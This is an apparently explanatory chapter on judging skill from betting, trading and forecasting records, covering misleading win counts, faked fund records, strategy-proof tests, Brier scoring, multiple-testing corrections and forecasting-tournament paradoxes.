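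Testing by betting also requires care when bets are not independent. If a player wins 100 bets on a single toss, a tester who multiplies the imaginary dollar by 1.1 for each win ends up with nearly $13,800, even though an uninformed player has a 50% chance of winning all 100. The tester can stake only money already in hand, so they must divide it among bets that are open at the same time.

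## When does counting wins mislead?

A count of wins ignores the size of each win and loss. A player can win almost every bet and still lose money if the losses are much larger than the wins, or lose most bets and still make a profit if the wins are much larger.

### Winning 95% of bets and losing money

Suppose a bet wins $1 with a probability of 95% and loses $20 with a probability of 5%. The average result is

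0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 20 = −0.05,

a loss of five cents per bet. The chance of winning the first 50 bets in a row is 0.95^50, or 7.7%. Against a 50% baseline, the p-value of that unbroken record is 1/2^50, about one in a million billion. Even players who lose a few bets pass easily, because 32 wins in 50 are enough at the 5% level.

The test should instead compare the number of wins with the break-even rate of 20/21, or 95.24%. Against that rate, 50 wins in 50 bets have a p-value of 8.7%, and an unbroken run of wins must reach 62 before the p-value falls below 5%.

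Looking at profit instead of wins doesn't solve the problem in a short record. A player who loses no more than two of the 50 bets still makes a profit, and this happens 54% of the time.

### Doubling the stake after each loss

A gambler can produce a similar record from fair coin tosses by varying the stakes. The gambler bets $1, doubles the stake after each loss and stops at the first win, which always leaves a profit of $1 for the round. With $1,023, the gambler can afford ten losses in a row (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512). A round fails only if all ten tosses lose, which has a probability of 1/1,024, so the gambler wins 99.9% of rounds. The expected profit is

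(1,023/1,024) × 1 − (1/1,024) × 1,023 = 0.

About half the gamblers who play this way win all of their first 700 rounds. Gamblers who use it to bet on red at a single-zero roulette wheel still win 99.87% of rounds, but they lose an average of 31 cents per round.

Counting tosses instead of rounds removes the illusion, because the gambler wins only half of the tosses. Comparing the gambler with simulated random players also works if they follow the same doubling rule. Over 100 rounds, 91% of these players win every round, so a perfect record is not unusual. If the random players instead staked $1 on each toss, almost none would match the gambler's $100 profit, and the doubling would look like skill.

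### Losing most trades without losing money

Trend followers buy what has been rising, bet against what has been falling, and get out when the price turns. They take many small losses while waiting for a few large gains. Potters and Bouchaud (2005), in *Trend followers lose more often than they gain*, argue that the share of winning trades therefore reveals a manager's style and not how reliable the manager is. If f is the share of winning trades, G the average gain and L the average loss, the manager makes money when

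f × G > (1 − f) × L.

In their simplest example, a price moves up or down by one unit at each step, with equal probability. The trader buys after a rise and sells after the first fall. Half of the trades lose one unit because the price falls immediately. A quarter break even because the price rises once and then falls. The other quarter gain two units on average. The trader wins only one trade in four, yet the average result is zero, as it must be for any strategy on a random price.

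Potters and Bouchaud also simulated a trend-following rule on the exchange rate between the Swiss franc and the dollar from 1985 to 2005. About 60% of the trades lost money, close to the 63.5% that their model predicts for a random price. A trader who bets on reversals has the opposite pattern, with frequent small gains and occasional large losses.

Returns with many small losses and a few large gains are called positively skewed. Sepp and Lucic (2026) prove in *The Science and Practice of Trend-Following Systems* that trend following produces such returns even when prices are pure noise, so the skew is not evidence of skill. To make money, trend following also needs something like a tendency for price moves to continue in the same direction. *Risk Premia* (2014) reports highly significant excess returns from trend following over the past two centuries, which is evidence that markets have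 met this condition.

A simulation by the asset manager Newfound Research shows that a strategy can be useful even when most of its predictions are wrong. It used two common trend signals to decide each month whether to hold each of 30 US industries or keep the money in cash. The signals predicted the next month's direction correctly only 42% and 41% of the time. Before costs, following them still returned about as much as holding all 30 industries throughout, with much less volatility, because it avoided many of the largest falls.

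### Testing money instead of wins

The usual test for profits is the t-test, introduced earlier for fund returns. The t statistic is the average profit per bet divided by its standard error. In a long record without skill, t approximately follows a normal distribution, and a value above about 1.65 is significant at the 5% level. The test accounts for the size of each win and loss in the record, but not for losses that haven't happened yet.

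For the bet that wins $1 or loses $20, 36% of players win all of their first 20 bets. Their results hardly vary, so the standard error is close to zero, t is enormous and they all pass the t-test. After 100 bets, about 12% of players pass, although the bet loses money on average. The problem disappears only in much longer records, with about 3% passing after 1,000 bets.

A permutation test does not need the normal distribution. The simplest version gives each profit or loss a random plus or minus sign. This assumes that without skill, a gain and a loss of the same size are equally likely, which is false for this bet because a player can win $1 but never lose $1. For 50 wins in a row, the p-value is again 1/2^50. Resampling the record doesn't help either, because it can only draw results already in it.

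An unbroken record has to be about three times as long as the average wait for a rare loss to rule out that loss at the 5% level. The doubling gambler would need 3,067 straight winning rounds. A strategy that collapses once in 20 years on average would need 59 years without a collapse. Even this calculation requires knowing how large the loss could be, which an outsider cannot learn from a record that contains no such loss.

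### How to fake a manager's record

Some investment managers may create such records deliberately. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) describes an imaginary manager named Oz, who has no skill and starts a fund with $100 million. Oz sells 111 options at their fair price of $100,000 each. Each option pays $1 million if an event with a 10% probability, such as an unusually large rise in share prices, happens by the end of the year. Oz puts all the money, about $111 million, in government bonds that pay 4%.

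If the event does not happen, the fund owes nothing and has grown 15.5%, to $115.5 million. If it does happen, Oz pays out $111 million, which leaves the investors with about $4.5 million. The chance of five good years in a row is 0.9^5, or 59%. Oz charges the customary 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of the returns above the bond rate, and can expect to earn more than $19 million in fees over the five years.

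The same method can imitate any series of excess returns. To multiply the fund's value by a factor x, the manager sells x options for every dollar in the fund, each paying $1 with a probability of 1 − 1/x. At fair prices, the sale raises x − 1 dollars, so the fund now holds x dollars, exactly enough to cover the options. With a probability of 1/x it keeps all of this money, and otherwise it loses everything. The average is still one dollar, so the manager has added no value. For an excess return of α a year over T years, the probability of never being exposed is

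1 / (1 + α)^T.

| Imitated excess return per year | Survives 5 years | Survives 10 years | Survives 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 55% |
| 5% | 78% | 61% | 38% |
| 10% | 62% | 39% | 15% |

More frequent reporting does not help investors, because the manager can imitate daily returns with the same overall chance of survival. Penalties for poor performance do not solve the problem either. In Foster and Young's model, a penalty severe enough to keep out unskilled managers who are indifferent to risk would also keep out skilled ones, who would do better by investing their deposit themselves. Their later article, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers*, concludes that no pay scheme can separate the two groups by returns alone. Investors would also need to know what the managers hold.

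Foster and Young doubt that real managers use a scheme as transparent as Oz's, but they think some probably use more sophisticated versions. One is to sell insurance against sharp falls in share prices, which brings in steady income until a crash.

### A test that allows for hidden losses

The survival probabilities also suggest a test, because an unskilled manager has at most a 5% chance of multiplying a fund's value by 20 relative to its benchmark. For the same reason, a player with no information in testing by betting has at most a 5% chance of turning the imaginary dollar into $20.

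Foster and Young (2012), in *A Strategy-Proof Test of Portfolio Returns*, propose a test that assumes only that without skill, the expected excess return is zero in every period, whatever happened before. Foster, Stine and Young (2011), in *A Markov Test for Alpha*, develop a version that also adjusts for the fund's exposure to the market:

1. Subtract the risk-free return from the fund's return in each period.
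2. Subtract the part that the fund's average exposure to the market explains.
3. Compound what is left, as if one dollar had earned those returns.
4. Divide one by the final amount to get the p-value.

They tried the new test on an invented fund that held US shares and added 2% every six months by selling options, with a 2% chance of bankruptcy each time. The t-statistic was 17, which would usually be overwhelming evidence of skill, but the new test gave a p-value of 14%. They also describe a fund that gains about 0.33% a month in this way, with some random variation added. Its returns would look normal, and after 25 years a t-test would show a highly significant advantage of about 4% a year. The new test would give a p-value of about 37%, which is also the chance that such a fund survives for 25 years.

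The version with the market adjustment has to use the final value, not the highest value along the way. Foster and colleagues illustrate this with a fund that held twice the market's exposure from 1926 to mid-1968 and then bet against the market just as heavily until 2010. Its average exposure was zero, so the adjustment removed nothing. By mid-1968 the fund had grown 226-fold only because share prices had risen.

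#### The cost in power

Twenty-fold growth is a demanding standard. A manager who steadily beats the benchmark by 10% a year needs 31 years to reach it, and one who beats the benchmark by 5% a year needs 61.

Foster and colleagues reduce this drawback by calculating what the fund would have earned with borrowed money, which multiplies its gains and losses. The calculation includes the price of options that cap the loss in any period at 100%. These options are cheap for a well-known share but unavailable for a fund with a hidden risk of total loss, so the calculation cannot make a fake record look better.

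For Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, the p-value from 1976 to 2010 was 1.3% without borrowing and about 0.1% when five levels of exposure were averaged. Neither figure accounts for the fact that Berkshire was chosen because it had done so well.

If returns follow the standard lognormal model and the amount of borrowing is ideal, the test's power is at most about 31 percentage points lower than the t-test's at the 5% level and 28 points lower at the 1% level. For 80% power at the 5% level, t has to average 3.29 instead of 2.49, which takes about 75% more time. A manager with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.5 would need 43 years instead of 25. The test needs the extra time because it protects against losses that have not yet happened. An investor who can inspect a fund's holdings and rule out such losses doesn't need that protection.

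### Scoring probability forecasts

Counting correct calls also discards information when forecasters state probabilities. Suppose two forecasters pick the same winners in 100 matches and are right 70 times. One gave every pick a 70% chance and the other gave every pick 95%. They have the same number of correct calls, but the second was badly overconfident.

The Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, who published it in 1950, measures this difference. For an event with two possible outcomes, let f be the forecast probability and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is the average of

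(f − y)²

over all forecasts, so lower is better and zero is perfect. The first forecaster scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The second scores 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.27.

Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. The first forecaster does better than this, and the second does worse despite being right 70% of the time.

A constant forecast of 50% is too easy to beat when events are rare or very common. If 10% of events happen, always forecasting 10% gives a Brier score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, where lower is better. A forecaster who scores 0.12 does much better than a constant 50%, which scores 0.25, but worse than this base rate. The base rate should come from earlier events, because one calculated from the results under test would use hindsight. In a prediction market, the price is usually harder to beat than either.

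Forecasters cannot improve their expected score by exaggerating. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

(f − q)² + q × (1 − q).

The second term is the same for everyone, and the first is smallest when f equals q. Scoring rules that reward honest forecasts in this way are called proper.

#### A paired test

Some events are harder to predict than others, so two forecasters should be compared on the same ones. If r is the reference forecast, the improvement on each event is

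d = (r − y)² − (f − y)².

An analyst can then apply the t-test described above to these differences, using the average of d in place of the average profit. Pairing removes much of the variation caused by differences in how hard the events are to forecast. If several forecasts depend on the same event, the analyst should first average their differences, or else resample whole events.

Rare outcomes can make this test misleading too. Suppose the correct probability of each event is 3%, and an overconfident forecaster always says 0%. The 0% forecast scores 0.0009 better than a 3% forecast when the event does not happen and 0.0591 worse when it does. With 50 independent events, there is a 22% chance that none happens, in which case the overconfident forecaster scores better every time.

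A forecaster who fails to beat the reference may still have information. If the price implies 50%, the forecaster says 60% and the true probability is 55%, both are off by five points and their expected scores are equal. Yet the forecaster is right that the contract is too cheap, and buying it at 50 cents earns five cents on average.

### More accurate than the market, but losing money

Accurate forecasters can also lose money. Gu and colleagues point out that on one leaderboard where AI agents trade on their own forecasts, every agent lost money, although several forecast more accurately than the market. Fees and poor prices explain some losses, but a trader with a bad rule for choosing and sizing bets can lose money even without them.

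Suppose a forecaster estimates probabilities for 13 contracts, all priced at 50 cents. For 12 of them the forecaster says 52%, but the true probability is 48%. For the last the forecaster says 80%, and the true probability is 70%. The forecaster's expected Brier score is better than the market's, because the large improvement on the last contract outweighs the small errors on the others. But on average, buying one of each contract loses two cents on each of the 12 and gains 20 cents on the last, for a net loss of four cents.

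Gu and colleagues' solution is to bet more when the forecast is further from the price. Under the rule that corresponds to the Brier score, the number of contracts is proportional to f − r, where r is now the price, and a negative number means betting against the event. With one contract for each percentage point of disagreement, the forecaster in the example buys two contracts on each of the first 12 events and 30 on the last. The expected result is a loss of 48 cents on the first 12 and a gain of $6 on the last, for a net profit of $5.52.

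Some algebra shows why the rule works. If the forecaster buys 2 × (f − r) contracts, the profit is

2 × (f − r) × (y − r) = [(r − y)² − (f − y)²] + (f − r)².

The part in square brackets is the forecaster's improvement on the market's Brier score. The last term is the squared disagreement with the price, which cannot be negative. A forecaster who disagrees with the price and is more accurate on average therefore has a positive expected profit, unless fees and the trades' effect on the price cancel it out. Gu and colleagues derive similar rules for other proper scores. They also prove that any essentially different betting rule loses money for some forecasters who are more accurate than the market.

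When an event has several possible outcomes, a forecaster who is more accurate than the market overall can still lose money by betting only on the outcome where the two disagree most. In one example, the forecaster gives the first of three outcomes a 61% chance and the market gives it 10%, but the true probability is 5%. The forecaster is more accurate than the market across all three outcomes, mainly because the market has greatly overpriced the second. Betting only on the first still loses five cents per contract on average.

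#### Results for AI forecasters

Gu and colleagues tested the rules on 94,453 forecasts that 18 AI forecasters made about events on Kalshi and Polymarket. Some of the forecasters were the same model with different instructions. Five forecasters were significantly more accurate than the market in a paired comparison that resampled whole events. The table gives their simulated returns and those of one version of GPT-5.5, which was less accurate than the market. The last two columns come from subtracting the differences Gu and colleagues report. A positive score difference means the AI was more accurate.

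| Forecaster | Score difference from market | Stakes proportional to disagreement | Equal bets on every market | Equal bets on the largest disagreement per event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (B) | +0.0076 | +38.9% | +8.6% | +8.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | +0.0039 | +29.0% | +2.2% | −19.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (A) | +0.0039 | +27.9% | +2.0% | −8.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.0033 | +26.7% | +4.3% | −13.2% |
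| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.0028 | +25.9% | +5.8% | −32.9% |
| GPT-5.5 (B) | −0.0059 | +16.8% | +3.8% | −3.5% |

Four of the five more accurate forecasters would have lost money by betting on the largest disagreement in each event. The Kelly rule did even worse. It lost the whole bankroll for many models because it treats each forecast as the true probability. But the proportional rule did not make up for weak forecasts, and the other 12 forecasters had returns between about −7% and +7%.

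The simulation used the quoted buying and selling prices but assumed that bets of any size would leave them unchanged. Large bets in thinly traded markets would have earned less.

GPT-5.5 (B) made a profit despite being less accurate than the market. As a share of the money staked, its worse score reduced its profit by 15.4 points, but the disagreement term added 32.2. Its bets tended to be on the right side, even though its probabilities were often too far from the price. A profit under this rule is therefore evidence that a forecaster has information missing from the price, but not that its probabilities are more accurate than the market's.

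## How should the best of many records be judged?

The Economist's *False hope* (2015) describes a fraud that produces perfect forecasting records without any forecasting skill. A promoter emails 100,000 people about a share picked at random, telling half that it will rise over the next week and half that it will fall. The next week, the promoter emails only the 50,000 who received the correct prediction, again telling half to expect a rise and half a fall. After ten weeks of this, about 98 people have seen ten correct predictions in a row, and the promoter offers to manage their savings.

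The promoter sent out every possible sequence of ten calls, so some recipients were certain to see a perfect record. Each of them can work out that a guesser has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten calls right. A perfect record would be good evidence of skill if they had chosen the tipster before the first call.

*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) compares this fraud to the honest search for a good forecasting model and to investment funds that advertise their past performance. In each case people see a record because it was good, and the binomial test does not account for this selection.

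### The chance that someone does well

Suppose that m players without information make independent attempts, and that each has a probability p of matching a certain record. The probability that none of them does is (1 − p)^m, so the probability that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^m.

With a threshold of 5% and 100 players, the chance of at least one false positive is 99.4%.

Berdondini gives the example of ten people who each make 100 even-chance predictions. Nine are right 50 times and one is right 65 times. A single guesser has a 0.18% chance of getting at least 65 right. The chance that the best of ten guessers does so is 1 − (1 − 0.0018)^10, or about 1.7%. Berdondini's figure of 16% is an arithmetic error. The best record is still significant, but its p-value is about ten times higher than it would be for a single guesser.

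A participant who had never heard of the other nine would calculate 0.18%. Berdondini argues that the figure based on more information is right and that everyone's attempts at the same problem should count. This goes too far if someone chose the participant beforehand, because counting the other attempts corrects for choosing a record by its result. An employer who had decided to follow one particular participant, whatever the results, could use 0.18%, because the other nine did not affect which record the employer examined.

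### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. For the ten forecasters it gives 1.8%, almost the same result as the exact formula. It remains valid when the records are linked, although it may then be much too strict.

Bonferroni's method controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false positive. Holm's method also controls it but is slightly less strict. It multiplies the lowest of m p-values by m, the next lowest by m − 1, and so on. It then raises any adjusted p-value that is lower than the one before it to match.

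Another approach is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the records that pass. The p-values are ranked from lowest to highest, and the one at rank i is compared with the limit

5% × i / (m × c), where c = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

The largest p-value that is within its limit passes, and so do all the smaller ones. The factor c makes the method valid however the tests are linked. If the tests are independent, c can be 1.

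Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, compare the three methods on six trading strategies. For six tests, c is 2.45.

| Strategy | p-value alone | Bonferroni | Holm | Limit for a 5% false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 0.34% |
| 2 | 0.90% | 5.4% | 4.5% | 0.68% |
| 3 | 1.28% | 7.7% | 5.1% | 1.02% |
| 4 | 1.35% | 8.1% | 5.1% | 1.36% |
| 5 | 4.50% | 27% | 9.0% | 1.70% |
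| 6 | 6.00% | 36% | 9.0% | 2.04% |

Five strategies would pass if each were tested on its own. One passes with Bonferroni's method, two with Holm's and four with the false discovery rate. The fourth p-value is just within its limit under the false discovery rate, so the three strategies with smaller p-values pass too. Harvey and Liu recommend the false discovery rate for finance. They think that avoiding every error makes sense for a space mission, where one faulty part can be catastrophic, but that an asset manager can tolerate a few bad strategies among many good ones.

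Stricter thresholds reduce power, but the number of bets needed grows much more slowly than the number of bettors. With 1,000 bettors, Bonferroni's method requires a p-value of 0.005% or lower. A bettor with a true win rate of 55% then needs about 2,240 bets for 80% power, less than four times the 617 needed in a single test. If the p-values come from random reference strategies, each bettor also needs at least 19,999 random runs, because fewer cannot produce a p-value that low.

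### Simulating the best of all the rules

Trading rules are often variations on one idea, so their results are closely linked and a correction that treats them as separate attempts is too harsh. White's method, called the Reality Check, uses the links in the data:

1. For each rule and each day, calculate how much better the rule did than a benchmark. Let d_k be the average for rule k over n days.
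2. Find the best result, V = max √n × d_k, taking the maximum over all the rules tried.
3. Draw a new series of days in random blocks, as in the block bootstrap described earlier, using the same days for every rule. Let d*_k be the new averages.
4. Calculate V* = max √n × (d*_k − d_k). Subtracting the real averages removes any true advantage, so V* shows how good the best rule looks through luck alone.
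5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at least 500 times. The p-value is the share of runs in which V* is at least as high as V.

White tried this on forecasts of the S&P 500 index for 758 trading days between 1991 and 1994. There were 3,654 models, one for each set of three indicators drawn from 29 that were popular with traders, such as recent price trends. The best model predicted the direction of the market correctly on 54.7% of days, against 50.8% for a benchmark based only on the average past return.

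The best of the 3,654 models had a p-value of 0.36% when tested as if it were the only one. The Reality Check raised this to 20.4%, so luck could easily explain the result. Bonferroni's method would have given 100%. Only about 63 independent attempts would raise the p-value from 0.36% to 20.4%, which shows how much the models overlapped.

Adding bad rules to the search can make the Reality Check miss a good one. Step 4 treats every rule as if it were exactly as good as the benchmark, including rules that did terribly. If their results are also erratic, they often produce the highest value in the simulation. In 2005, the economist Peter Hansen addressed this with a version that divides each rule's result by its standard error and stops rules that did far worse than the benchmark from influencing the p-value.

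The same idea works for players. Each run of the simulation generates a random version of every player's record and keeps the best one. The p-value comes from comparing the real winner's record with these simulated best records. If the players bet on the same events, each run must use the same outcomes for all of them.

### Deflating the Sharpe ratio

The deflated Sharpe ratio of Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, corrects for the number of strategies tried and for returns that do not follow a normal distribution. It first estimates the Sharpe ratio that the best of m worthless strategies would have on average. In the notation of LuxAlgo's *Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, with m for the number of independent trials, this is

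SR* = √V × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/m) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(m × e))].

Here V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. The part in square brackets is about 1.6 for ten trials, 2.5 for 100 and 3.3 for 1,000. Noguer i Alonso uses a simpler approximation, √(2 × ln m), which gives a somewhat high 3.0 for 100 trials.

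The second step compares the reported Sharpe ratio, SR, with this hurdle:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR*) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g3 × SR + (g4 − 1) × SR² / 4)].

T is the number of returns, g3 is their skewness, and g4 is their kurtosis, which measures how often extreme returns occur and equals 3 for a normal distribution. SR and SR* are per-period ratios, so they must be daily if the returns are daily.

Suppose someone tries 100 independent strategies on five years of daily data and reports the best, which has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5. Judged on its own, that record has a t-statistic of 3.4 and a p-value of 0.04%. But over five years, the annual Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so the best of 100 worthless strategies would average about 1.13. If returns are normal, the deflated Sharpe ratio is about 0.79, well below the 0.95 needed to pass a test at the 5%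 level.

The deflated ratio is a stricter standard than the formula for independent attempts, by which 100 worthless strategies would produce a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 or higher only 3.9% of the time. It treats the expected best result as a fixed hurdle and also allows for the full luck of a single record. The strategy would need a Sharpe ratio of about 1.87 to pass, whereas the other formula requires 1.47. The result depends on the choice of method even when everyone agrees on the number of trials. The deflated ratio's adjustment for skewness uses only the returns in the record, so it cannot account for the hidden losses discussed in the previous section.

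Harvey and Liu instead correct the p-value for the number of tests and convert it back into a Sharpe ratio. A strategy with an annual ratio of 0.75 over 20 years has a p-value of 0.08% in their two-sided test. If it was the best of 200, the corrected p-value is 15%, which corresponds to a ratio of only 0.32.

Harvey and Liu show that the right reduction to a reported Sharpe ratio varies greatly, though investors often simply halve it. Assuming 50 tests, the reduction is 50% for a strategy of buying shares that are cheap relative to earnings and 8% for one that favours shares with low exposure to the market. The second strategy had a higher ratio (0.78 against 0.43) and a much longer record, about 87 years. The reduced ratio measures evidence and should not be read as a forecast of the strategy's performance.

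### Attempts that nobody recorded

All these corrections require knowing the number of attempts, and most also require the results. Failed strategies usually go unrecorded, and losing tipsters stop publishing. Harvey and Liu count at least 316 published factors tested as explanations of share returns, but think thousands more may have gone unreported. White's method can include other researchers' models only if those researchers share their results.

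An outsider can instead ask how many attempts it would take to explain a record. Setting 1 − (1 − p)^m equal to 5% and solving for m gives

m = ln(0.95) / ln(1 − p), or about 0.051 / p.

The forecaster's 65 correct calls out of 100 are significant at the 5% level only if no more than 29 people could have tried. For 540 wins in 1,000 even bets, the limit is eight attempts. For 600 wins in 1,000, it is more than 300 million, so no plausible number of hidden failures could explain that record. Judging a record this way requires knowing only whether the number of attempts could exceed the limit, not the exact number.

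### How likely is skill after a significant result?

Even a corrected p-value does not give the probability of skill, which depends on how common skilled players are.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 players are skilled, and that every player takes a test with a 5% threshold and 80% power. Then 80 of the skilled players pass, and 495 of the other 9,900 pass by luck. Only 14% of the 575 players with significant results are skilled.

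In general, let s be the share of skilled players, w the power and α the threshold. A share s × w of all players are skilled and pass, and a share (1 − s) × α are unskilled and pass, so

P(skilled, given a pass) = s × w / [s × w + (1 − s) × α].

This is a case of Bayes' theorem. The table shows the result for a 5% threshold with 80% power and with 24% power. A test on 100 even bets has 24% power to detect a true win rate of 55%.

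| Share of players who are skilled | Skilled among those who pass, 80% power | Skilled among those who pass, 24% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 5% |
| 5% | 46% | 20% |
| 10% | 64% | 35% |
| 50% | 94% | 83% |

A short record is thus a double problem. It misses most skilled players, and a larger share of those it finds are lucky.

The same arithmetic applies to research findings. The Economist quotes Harvey and Liu as concluding that most empirical research in finance is probably false. Suppose a test detects 80% of true ideas (its power) and wrongly passes 5% of false ones (its significance threshold). If fewer than one in 17 of the ideas tested are true, more than half of the significant findings are false.

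#### Using the whole record

A pass-or-fail result treats a player who barely passes the same as one with an overwhelming record. The likelihood ratio from Wald's test instead uses the exact number of wins. Multiplying the prior odds that a player is skilled by this ratio gives the odds after the test.

If 1% of players have a true win rate of 55% and the rest have 50%, the odds that a given player is skilled are 1 to 99 before looking at their record. A player who just passes the 617-bet test, with 330 wins, has a likelihood ratio of 3.4, meaning that a skilled player is 3.4 times as likely as an unskilled one to produce that record. This raises the probability of skill from 1% to about 3%. For 540 wins in 1,000 bets, the ratio is 20 and the probability is 17%. For 600 wins in 1,000, the ratio is 3.4 million, so the player is almost certainly skilled.

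This calculation needs no extra correction for picking the best of many records, because the low starting odds already reflect how many unskilled players there are. But those odds have to be estimated, and if the estimate is wrong, the result will be too.

#### Estimating how many players are skilled

The number of players who pass can provide a rough estimate. If a share r of all players pass, then r = s × w + (1 − s) × α, which gives

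s = (r − α) / (w − α).

In the study of Polymarket accounts that bet on dates, 7.8% had significant profits. With a 5% threshold and an assumed power of 80%, the formula gives a skilled share of 0.028/0.75, or about 3.7% of all accounts. About 38% of the accounts with significant profits would then be skilled. Researchers have applied a more elaborate form of this reasoning to mutual funds, as discussed later.

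The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the test. If linked bets or a poor baseline let 7% of unskilled accounts pass instead of 5%, the estimated share of skilled accounts falls to 1.1%. The estimate also assumes that each account either has skill or has none, although real players have edges of many sizes.

### Shrinking records towards the average

When skill varies by degree, the better question is how large a player's edge probably is. The best records combine skill with good luck, and only the skill will last, so the estimate should lie between the player's record and the average of all players:

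estimated win rate = average + B × (observed rate − average), where

B = variance of true win rates / (variance of true win rates + variance due to luck).

Shrinkage estimates a bettor's true win rate by moving the observed rate toward the group average. The estimate keeps a fraction B of the gap between the two, where B is the variance in true win rates divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to luck. Suppose that bettors on even chances have true win rates that average 50%, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Over 100 bets, luck has a standard deviation of five points, so B = 4 / (4 + 25) = 0.14, and a bettor who won 60% has an estimated true rate of 51.4%. Over 1,000 bets, the variance due to luck falls to 2.5, B rises to 0.62, and a record of 60% gives an estimate of 56.2%.

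In a group of 1,000 such bettors, the best record over 100 bets would be about 67 wins. The estimate of this winner's true win rate is only 52.4%, about the break-even rate for point-spread bets. Someone who copied the winner's point-spread bets would therefore expect to make almost nothing.

The spread of true win rates can be estimated by subtracting the variance due to luck from the observed variance. If the observed win rates over 100 bets have a standard deviation of 5.4 points, their variance is about 29. Luck accounts for 25 of that, which leaves about 4 for differences in skill.

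The formula works best if true win rates follow a normal distribution. If a few players have a large edge and nearly everyone else has none, it underestimates the edge of those few and overestimates the edge of players who have good records only by luck.

### Testing the winner on new bets

The natural check on a selected record is a hold-out test, which uses only bets that played no part in the selection. Luck in the first set of bets does not carry over to independent new ones, so the ordinary p-value is valid again, regardless of how many attempts came before or whether anyone recorded them.

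If the 98 people in the tipster fraud waited for one more weekly tip, it would be wrong for 49 of them. If they waited for five, only about three would still have a tipster with a perfect record. The forecaster with 65 correct calls could likewise be tested on 100 new ones. The passing score would be 59 correct, which a guesser reaches about 4% of the time and a forecaster with a true accuracy of 65% reaches about 91% of the time.

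In the example with 10,000 players, a second test with the same power would pass 64 of the 80 skilled players and about 25 of the 495 lucky ones, raising the share of skilled players among those who pass from 14% to 72%. If the aim is to avoid any false positive among the finalists, the second test still needs a correction, but only for the number of finalists.

#### When the new bets come from old data

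Waiting for new bets takes time, so analysts often split an existing record, using one part to select candidates and the other to test them. Harvey and Liu point out that this weakens both tests. Bad luck hides some real edges in a short first part, and a short second part has too little data to tell the remaining candidates apart.

Suppose 100 bettors place 1,000 bets each, and one has a true win rate of 55% while the rest have no edge. One method uses 500 of each bettor's bets to select finalists at the 5% level, then tests the five or so finalists at the 1% level on their other 500 bets. The skilled bettor passes both tests about a third of the time. A single test on all 1,000 bets with Bonferroni's correction finds the same bettor about 45% of the time. Correcting for the number of attempts can therefore be better than splitting the data when all the attempts are known. Hold-out tests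 are most valuable when the number of attempts is unknown.

A hold-out test also works only once. As Harvey and Liu describe, a researcher whose strategy fails may revise it and test it again on the same hold-out data, which then becomes part of the selection. Outsiders cannot tell whether this happened. Harvey and Liu tentatively propose selecting strategies with a lenient threshold, such as a p-value of 20%, and keeping those that pass both a hold-out test and a corrected test on all the data.

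Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, in *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, replace the single split with many. Their method cuts the history into an even number of blocks, uses half of them to pick the best strategy and ranks that strategy on the other half. It repeats this for every possible choice of halves, of which there are 12,870 with 16 blocks. If the selected strategy often ranks below the median on the other half, the selection is mostly picking up luck. This tests the selection process, and the chosen strategy may still be good or bad.

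According to The Economist, Harvey considers the future the only true test, because researchers already know what happened in the past. Few investors have the patience to wait for it. Polymarket's trading records are public, so researchers can track how successful accounts perform afterwards. A later section describes the results.

### Why the best forecaster often doesn't win

In a forecasting tournament, all contestants answer the same questions, so no one gets an easier set. Even so, *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2021) shows that the winner of a large tournament is not always likely to be one of the most accurate contestants.

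Contestants state a probability for each of n events. Their score is the Brier score added up over the events instead of averaged, so lower is again better. If q_i is the true probability of event i and f_i is the forecast, the expected total is

Σ q_i × (1 − q_i) + n × σ², where σ² is the average of (f_i − q_i)².

Only the second term differs between contestants. It depends on σ, the contestant's typical error in estimating probabilities.

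Aldous simulated tournaments with 100 questions, whose true probabilities ranged from 5% to 95%. Each contestant's forecasts were off by a fixed amount, and were equally likely to be too high or too low. In a contest between two people, the more accurate one usually won. Someone whose forecasts were off by 10 percentage points won 78% of the time against someone off by 15 points, and 92% of the time against someone off by 20 points.

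Aldous then entered 300 contestants with errors spread evenly from zero to 30 points. The winner was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate contestants never won.

#### How errors help

Aldous explains the result with a simpler tournament in which all 100 events have a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster always says 50% and scores exactly 25. A contestant who says 40% or 60% at random has an expected score of 26, with a standard deviation of one point. This contestant has about a 14% chance of beating the perfect forecaster, because the errors may happen to lean toward the actual outcomes. Among 100 such contestants, at least one is almost certain to do so.

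With a typical error of σ, the expected score is 25 + 100 × σ² and its standard deviation is 10 × σ. The best of 100 equally accurate contestants is usually about 2.5 standard deviations better than average, so the best score is about

25 + 100 × σ² − 25 × σ.

This is lowest, at about 23.4, when σ is 0.125. The penalty for small errors is tiny because it depends on their square, while the luck they add is proportional to their size. Contestants who are off by about 12 points therefore have the best chance of producing the winner. The most accurate contestants all make nearly the same forecasts and get nearly the same score, so adding more of them hardly improves the chance that one of them gets an exceptional score.

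More questions reduce the effect. With 1,000 questions, the most favourable error in this example falls from 12.5 points to about four.

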